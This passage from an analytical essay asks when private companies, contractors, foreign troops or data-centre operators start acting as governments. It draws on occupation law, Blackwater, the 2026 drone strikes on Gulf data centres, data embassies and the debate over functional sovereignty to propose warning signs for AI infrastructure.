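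The zone then had to work out which of its activities had always been services. *A letter from Próspera ZEDE's Technical Secretary Jorge Colindres* asked residents to sign an addition to their agreements. The addition assigned to private companies whatever they could do by contract under ordinary Honduran law and reserved the rest for the zone.

The attorney general's office thinks the zone has no powers left. On 21 September 2026 it filed a criminal complaint against Colindres and another man, alleging treason and usurpation of public functions. According to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026), the office says that six days earlier Colindres had sworn in the other man as a "civil prosecutor", whose duties included jurisdiction, compulsory tax collection and public order. If the allegation is true, the zone was still claiming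 the powers that most clearly distinguish a government from a property developer. The company behind Próspera said it was not a party to the complaint and proposed talks with the state about which rules now apply to it.

La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal* reports that businesses there continue to operate without the special legal regime. The company is also claiming compensation from Honduras before an international tribunal. La Prensa puts the possible cost at about $1.63 billion, while IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) puts the size of the dispute at $10.8 billion. Honduras could therefore abolish the zone's powers, but it may still have to compensate the company.

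### When an army governs

Under Article 42 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, territory is occupied when it is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army". The International Committee of the Red Cross guide *Occupation and international humanitarian law* explains that only the facts determine whether territory is occupied. The law of occupation applies even if the army met no resistance, calls itself a liberator, or has the Security Council's approval.

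The ICRC's *International humanitarian law and policy on Occupation* defines occupation as effective control that a state exercises over territory to which it has no sovereign title, without the consent of the territory's government. Foreign troops whom a government has genuinely invited are not occupiers, even if they control a large area. If the government withdraws its consent and the troops stay in control, the law of occupation may begin to apply.

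An occupier that controls territory has duties to the people living there. Article 43 requires it to restore and ensure public order and safety as far as possible, and to respect existing laws unless absolutely prevented. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, it must do all it can to provide food and medical care and maintain public health. It may not deport the inhabitants, punish them collectively, or settle its own civilians among them.

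People under military occupation can't give up their legal protections, and local authorities can't waive them on their behalf. Lawmakers fixed the occupier's duties in advance because a population under military control is in no position to bargain. Contracts with evaluators are very different, since Anthropic and METR can renegotiate nearly every term between them.

Iraq is a modern example. In May 2003 the Security Council recognised the United States and the United Kingdom as occupying powers. Their Coalition Provisional Authority governed until 28 June 2004 and issued orders on matters including taxes, foreign investment and traffic. Civilians ran the Authority, but it was a military administration by the six tests because it depended on an army that Iraq's government had not invited. The occupation formally ended when an interim Iraqi government took over and agreed that the troops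 could stay.

### Armed contractors

The Authority also hired armed contractors, including the American company Blackwater, which guarded its head, Paul Bremer. Blackwater had machine guns and helicopters, but it did not make laws, collect taxes, or have general authority over Iraqis. The Authority held those powers and remained responsible for governing no matter whom it hired.

Armed contractors can do terrible harm, but that does not make the company that employs them a government. In September 2007, Blackwater guards escorting an American convoy opened fire in Nisour Square in Baghdad and killed 17 people, by the Iraqi government's count. Weak accountability made the guards more dangerous. Before it dissolved, the Coalition Provisional Authority had issued an order giving contractors immunity from Iraqi courts. An American jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump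 pardoned them in December 2020.

Two international texts deal with such companies. Seventeen states drew up the first, the Montreux Document, in 2008, and more than 50 now support it. It restates the existing law for armed conflicts and adds good practices for states that hire contractors, states where contractors work, and states where the companies are based. A state that hires a contractor keeps its own legal obligations and may not hand over tasks that the law of war reserves for state officials, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp.

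The 2010 International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers is for the companies themselves. It lets guards use firearms only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a crime that gravely threatens life. An association of companies, governments and civil-society groups certifies and monitors members and handles complaints.

Neither text is legally binding. The association can expel a company but can't imprison a guard, so its power resembles that of a body that certifies AI developers. Governments and other customers can give companies a stronger reason to follow the Code by hiring only those that are certified.

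### Guarding a data centre

Most guards at data centres are much less heavily armed than Blackwater's were. They check badges, turn away intruders, and call the police. These are mostly things any property owner has the right to do, and the guards have no authority outside the site.

A state can give private guards additional powers. Virginia, which has an exceptionally large concentration of data centres, lets its courts appoint private guards as special conservators of the peace, who can have powers of arrest within an area the court sets. An arrest affects people who have no contract with the company, so the guard is exercising public power. But a court grants that power and can revoke it, and the guard has no authority over other parts of visitors' lives.

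Guards can do little against a missile. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, drones struck two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone strike landed near a third facility, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to Amazon's statement in Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, describes the sites as targets that Iran chose. Tom's Hardware, writing in the first days of the war, was less sure that the drones were aimed at Amazon.

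The strikes started fires, and the water used to put them out caused more damage. Banking apps and payment services failed across the region. In mid-September, more than 130 computing services at the Emirati site and 140 at the Bahraini one were still disrupted, and only five at each were back to normal. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers' data is permanently lost.

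Neither Amazon's statement nor the Journal's article identifies anyone defending these buildings. The Emirates' armed forces operate the country's air defences, and they had much else to protect, since Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the country during the war. Emirati officials have since raised the possibility of placing anti-drone systems beside data centres or building the centres underground.

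The legal risks depend on who operates the air defences. The Emirati army would be defending its own territory, but contractors hired by the data centre's owner may take on a soldier's risks. A data centre that serves an army can be a lawful target, and civilians who defend a lawful target against enemy forces lose their protection from attack while they do so. Iran has already accused several American technology companies of contributing to the attacks on it. An owner would therefore do better to leave air defence to the state, although the state may choose to protect a hospital or an airport first. Even if contractors did operate the air defences, they would not be a government, just as Blackwater was not.

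### A campus under another state's rules

The Emirates are also planning a data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi that would need five gigawatts of power. OpenAI was to be its first tenant, but had still not signed a lease in September 2026. American companies would run much of the computing on American chips, under conditions set by the US government. Microsoft's agreement with G42 already imposes security standards worked out with the US and Emirati governments.

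Such conditions let the United States decide which customers may use the chips and how the operator must protect them. This gives a foreign state functional authority, which it can enforce mainly by refusing to supply more chips. If someone steals a car on the campus, Emirati police make the arrest and an Emirati court tries the case. The Emirati government has also consented to the arrangement, so it is not an occupation.

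The Panama Canal Zone was a foreign-run project that included territorial government. In a 1903 treaty, Panama gave the United States the rights of a sovereign over a strip of land about ten miles wide, where it could build and run the canal. The United States governed the people who lived there, with an appointed governor and its own police, courts and schools. Panama recovered the territory in 1979 and the canal at the end of 1999. An AI campus in the UAE would start to resemble the Zone if American officers could arrest people there and Emirati courts could not hear their cases.

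### Data embassies and military bases

A data embassy is a set of servers that one state keeps in another, with immunity from the host. Estonia, which suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, signed the first such agreement with Luxembourg ten years later. Estonia keeps copies of essential records there, such as its land register, so that it can keep functioning if an attack destroys the originals. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission.

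The site of Estonia's data embassy remains part of Luxembourg, although the word "embassy" can suggest Estonian territory. Nobody lives there, and Estonia governs no one. The agreement limits what Luxembourg may do and gives Estonia no power over people outside the site. After the attacks in the Gulf, the Emirates let some organisations move data abroad that they must normally keep in the country, so more states may want a similar arrangement.

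The immunity would be more troubling if it covered a commercial AI model. Suppose Orrery, the imaginary developer, ran its newest model on servers protected by a friendly foreign government's immunity. The host country's regulator could not inspect the servers, and an evaluator with a legal right of access might be unable to exercise it. Orrery would still not be a government, but it could avoid the host government's oversight. The host could prevent this by limiting the immunity to a foreign state's own records.

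Developers may also build on military land. In October 2025 the US Air Force invited companies to propose AI data centres at five of its bases. A base commander decides who may enter, and so has strong power over anyone who works there. But the base is on American soil and civilian law still applies to the company, so this is not military administration. Outside evaluators would need the commander's permission to enter, as well as the developer's. A lease could solve this problem in advance by guaranteeing entry to evaluators who pass a background check.

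A military base abroad normally depends on an agreement with the host government. That agreement also determines which country's courts try the people who work there. A data centre on the base would come under the agreement, and the troops around it would not be occupiers as long as the host government consented.

### Troops at a developer's site

If soldiers took over a developer's offices and servers, the legal position would depend on whose soldiers they were.

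A government's troops can't occupy its own territory in the sense of the Hague Regulations, so whether they can legally seize property there depends on the country's constitution and statutes. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most US steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Within two months, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so without a law from Congress. A president who sent troops into a data centre would probably face the same question of authority.

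Hostile foreign troops can become occupiers, but a raid alone does not make them so. Under the chapter *Occupation* in an older US Army manual, an unresisted invasion remains an invasion until the invader has taken firm control of the area and intends to hold it. Soldiers who copy the model weights and leave the same night would therefore not be occupiers under the manual. The ICRC describes a disagreement about when the law of occupation begins to apply. Under its 1958 commentary, the law applies to troops as they advance, while under several military manuals it applies only once an army has enough authority to carry out all of an occupier's duties.

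The wider reading is better for the developer's staff because it would protect them as soon as soldiers had them under control. The narrower reading is more realistic for duties such as running hospitals, which a platoon in a server hall can't perform. Lawyers could reconcile the two by applying the bans on mistreatment immediately and the duties of government once the army can govern.

An occupying army may not confiscate private property. However, Article 53 of the Hague Regulations lets it seize privately owned communications equipment and munitions, as long as it returns them and pays compensation when peace is made. Whether this covers AI chips in a data center is an open question. The rules also fit model weights badly, because an army can copy a model without taking the original. The developer would then permanently lose control of the model despite still having it.

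### Functional sovereignty

The six tests are based on the assumption that government is tied to a place. The law professor Frank Pasquale disputes this in the LPE Project's *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty*. He draws on an earlier legal scholar, Robert Lee Hale, who held that government exists wherever one person or group can give orders and penalise those who disobey. On that view, a large platform such as Amazon already governs, because it sets the terms on which merchants sell and decides their disputes with customers. Pasquale calls this power functional sovereignty, and expects companies to take over more of the state's functions, one at a time. For example, Airbnb might in effect replace a city's housing regulators, and LinkedIn ratings might replace occupational licences.

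His explanation of how this happens is persuasive. When courts become too slow or expensive for small claims, customers sensibly turn to Amazon, which makes the courts matter even less. Merchants and shoppers also attract each other to the site, until neither group can easily leave. In a paper for Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, Pasquale warns that platforms will become the de facto sovereigns of this century if governments leave them unchecked. *Digital Sovereigns Big Tech and Nation-State Influence* (2025) makes a similar claim about companies worth more than a trillion dollars.

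The same thing could happen in AI if one cloud company hosted most developers, checked their customers' identities, wrote the safety rules, fined those who broke them and heard the appeals. A developer that disagreed could leave only by giving up frontier AI. The company would have the powers of a government over the whole industry while owning only its data centres.

Woods (2018) gives the main reply in *Tech Firms Are Not Sovereigns*. A company that dislikes a law has to lobby the state to change it, and if that fails, it must obey or leave the market. Apple refused to help the FBI unlock an iPhone, but a year later built a data centre in China to comply with Chinese law. *Sovereignty 2.0* describes an even plainer example from late 2020, when China stopped the financial company Ant Group from holding what would have been the largest public offering ever. Woods concludes that calling companies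 sovereign hides the more important contest, which is between states over whose rules apply.

Woods has the stronger argument about who holds final authority, at least for large states. The US export rule of November 2026 requires chip suppliers to question their customers about ownership. The Abu Dhabi campus also fits his account, because a government sets the conditions on the chips and the companies carry them out.

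Woods's reply works less well for a small country that depends on one American cloud company. The country can expel the company but may lose more than the company does. He also says that states prevail over the long run, but admits that companies can hold out for quite some time, which is too long for a developer cut off in the middle of training a model.

Part of the dispute is over definitions. Hale's definition covers employers, landlords and universities, so it helps identify private power but doesn't distinguish a harsh supplier from a government. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Competition law, a right of appeal or a public competitor can restrain a supplier, whereas people under a government need constitutional rights and a vote.

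### Signs that a service has become government

American courts have had to decide when a company is acting as a government. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), a shipbuilding company owned an entire town, with homes, streets and shops, and had a Jehovah's Witness arrested for handing out leaflets there. The Supreme Court held that the company had to respect freedom of speech, as a public town would. In 2020 a federal appeals court refused to extend that ruling to YouTube, although YouTube reaches far more people than any town. The court reasoned that YouTube performed only one function, hosting speech, whereas the Alabama company had run a whole community.

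The six tests point to similar warning signs in AI:

- The company makes rules for people who never agreed to deal with it, such as a data centre's neighbours.
- Its rules spread from the service to unrelated matters, such as where employees live or what customers say elsewhere.
- It charges people for being in a place, whether or not they buy anything.
- It detains people or evicts them on its own authority.
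- People can refuse its orders only by giving up their homes or their occupations.
- No court or legislature can overrule it soon enough to help.

The last sign matters most. A company that employs guards, provides housing and charges fees is still a private business as long as a judge can stop it, as one did in the case of the Alabama town. Without that check, even a narrow service could become oppressive, although it would be government in the full sense only if it also had general power over people's lives. The first sign is the next most serious, because people who never chose a company can't restrain it by taking their business elsewhere.

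Companies sometimes move openly into territorial government. Pasquale recalls that when Amazon was looking for a second headquarters, Stonecrest, a city in Georgia, offered to make Jeff Bezos mayor of 345 acres named "Amazon, Georgia". Amazon did not accept. In May 2025, residents around SpaceX's launch site in Texas, most of them employees or their relatives, voted 212 to 6 to form a city called Starbase and chose a SpaceX executive as mayor. Starbase has the same legal powers as any small Texas municipality. Those powers come from the state, and Texas courts can overrule the mayor, so SpaceX has not become a state even though its employees run the city's government.
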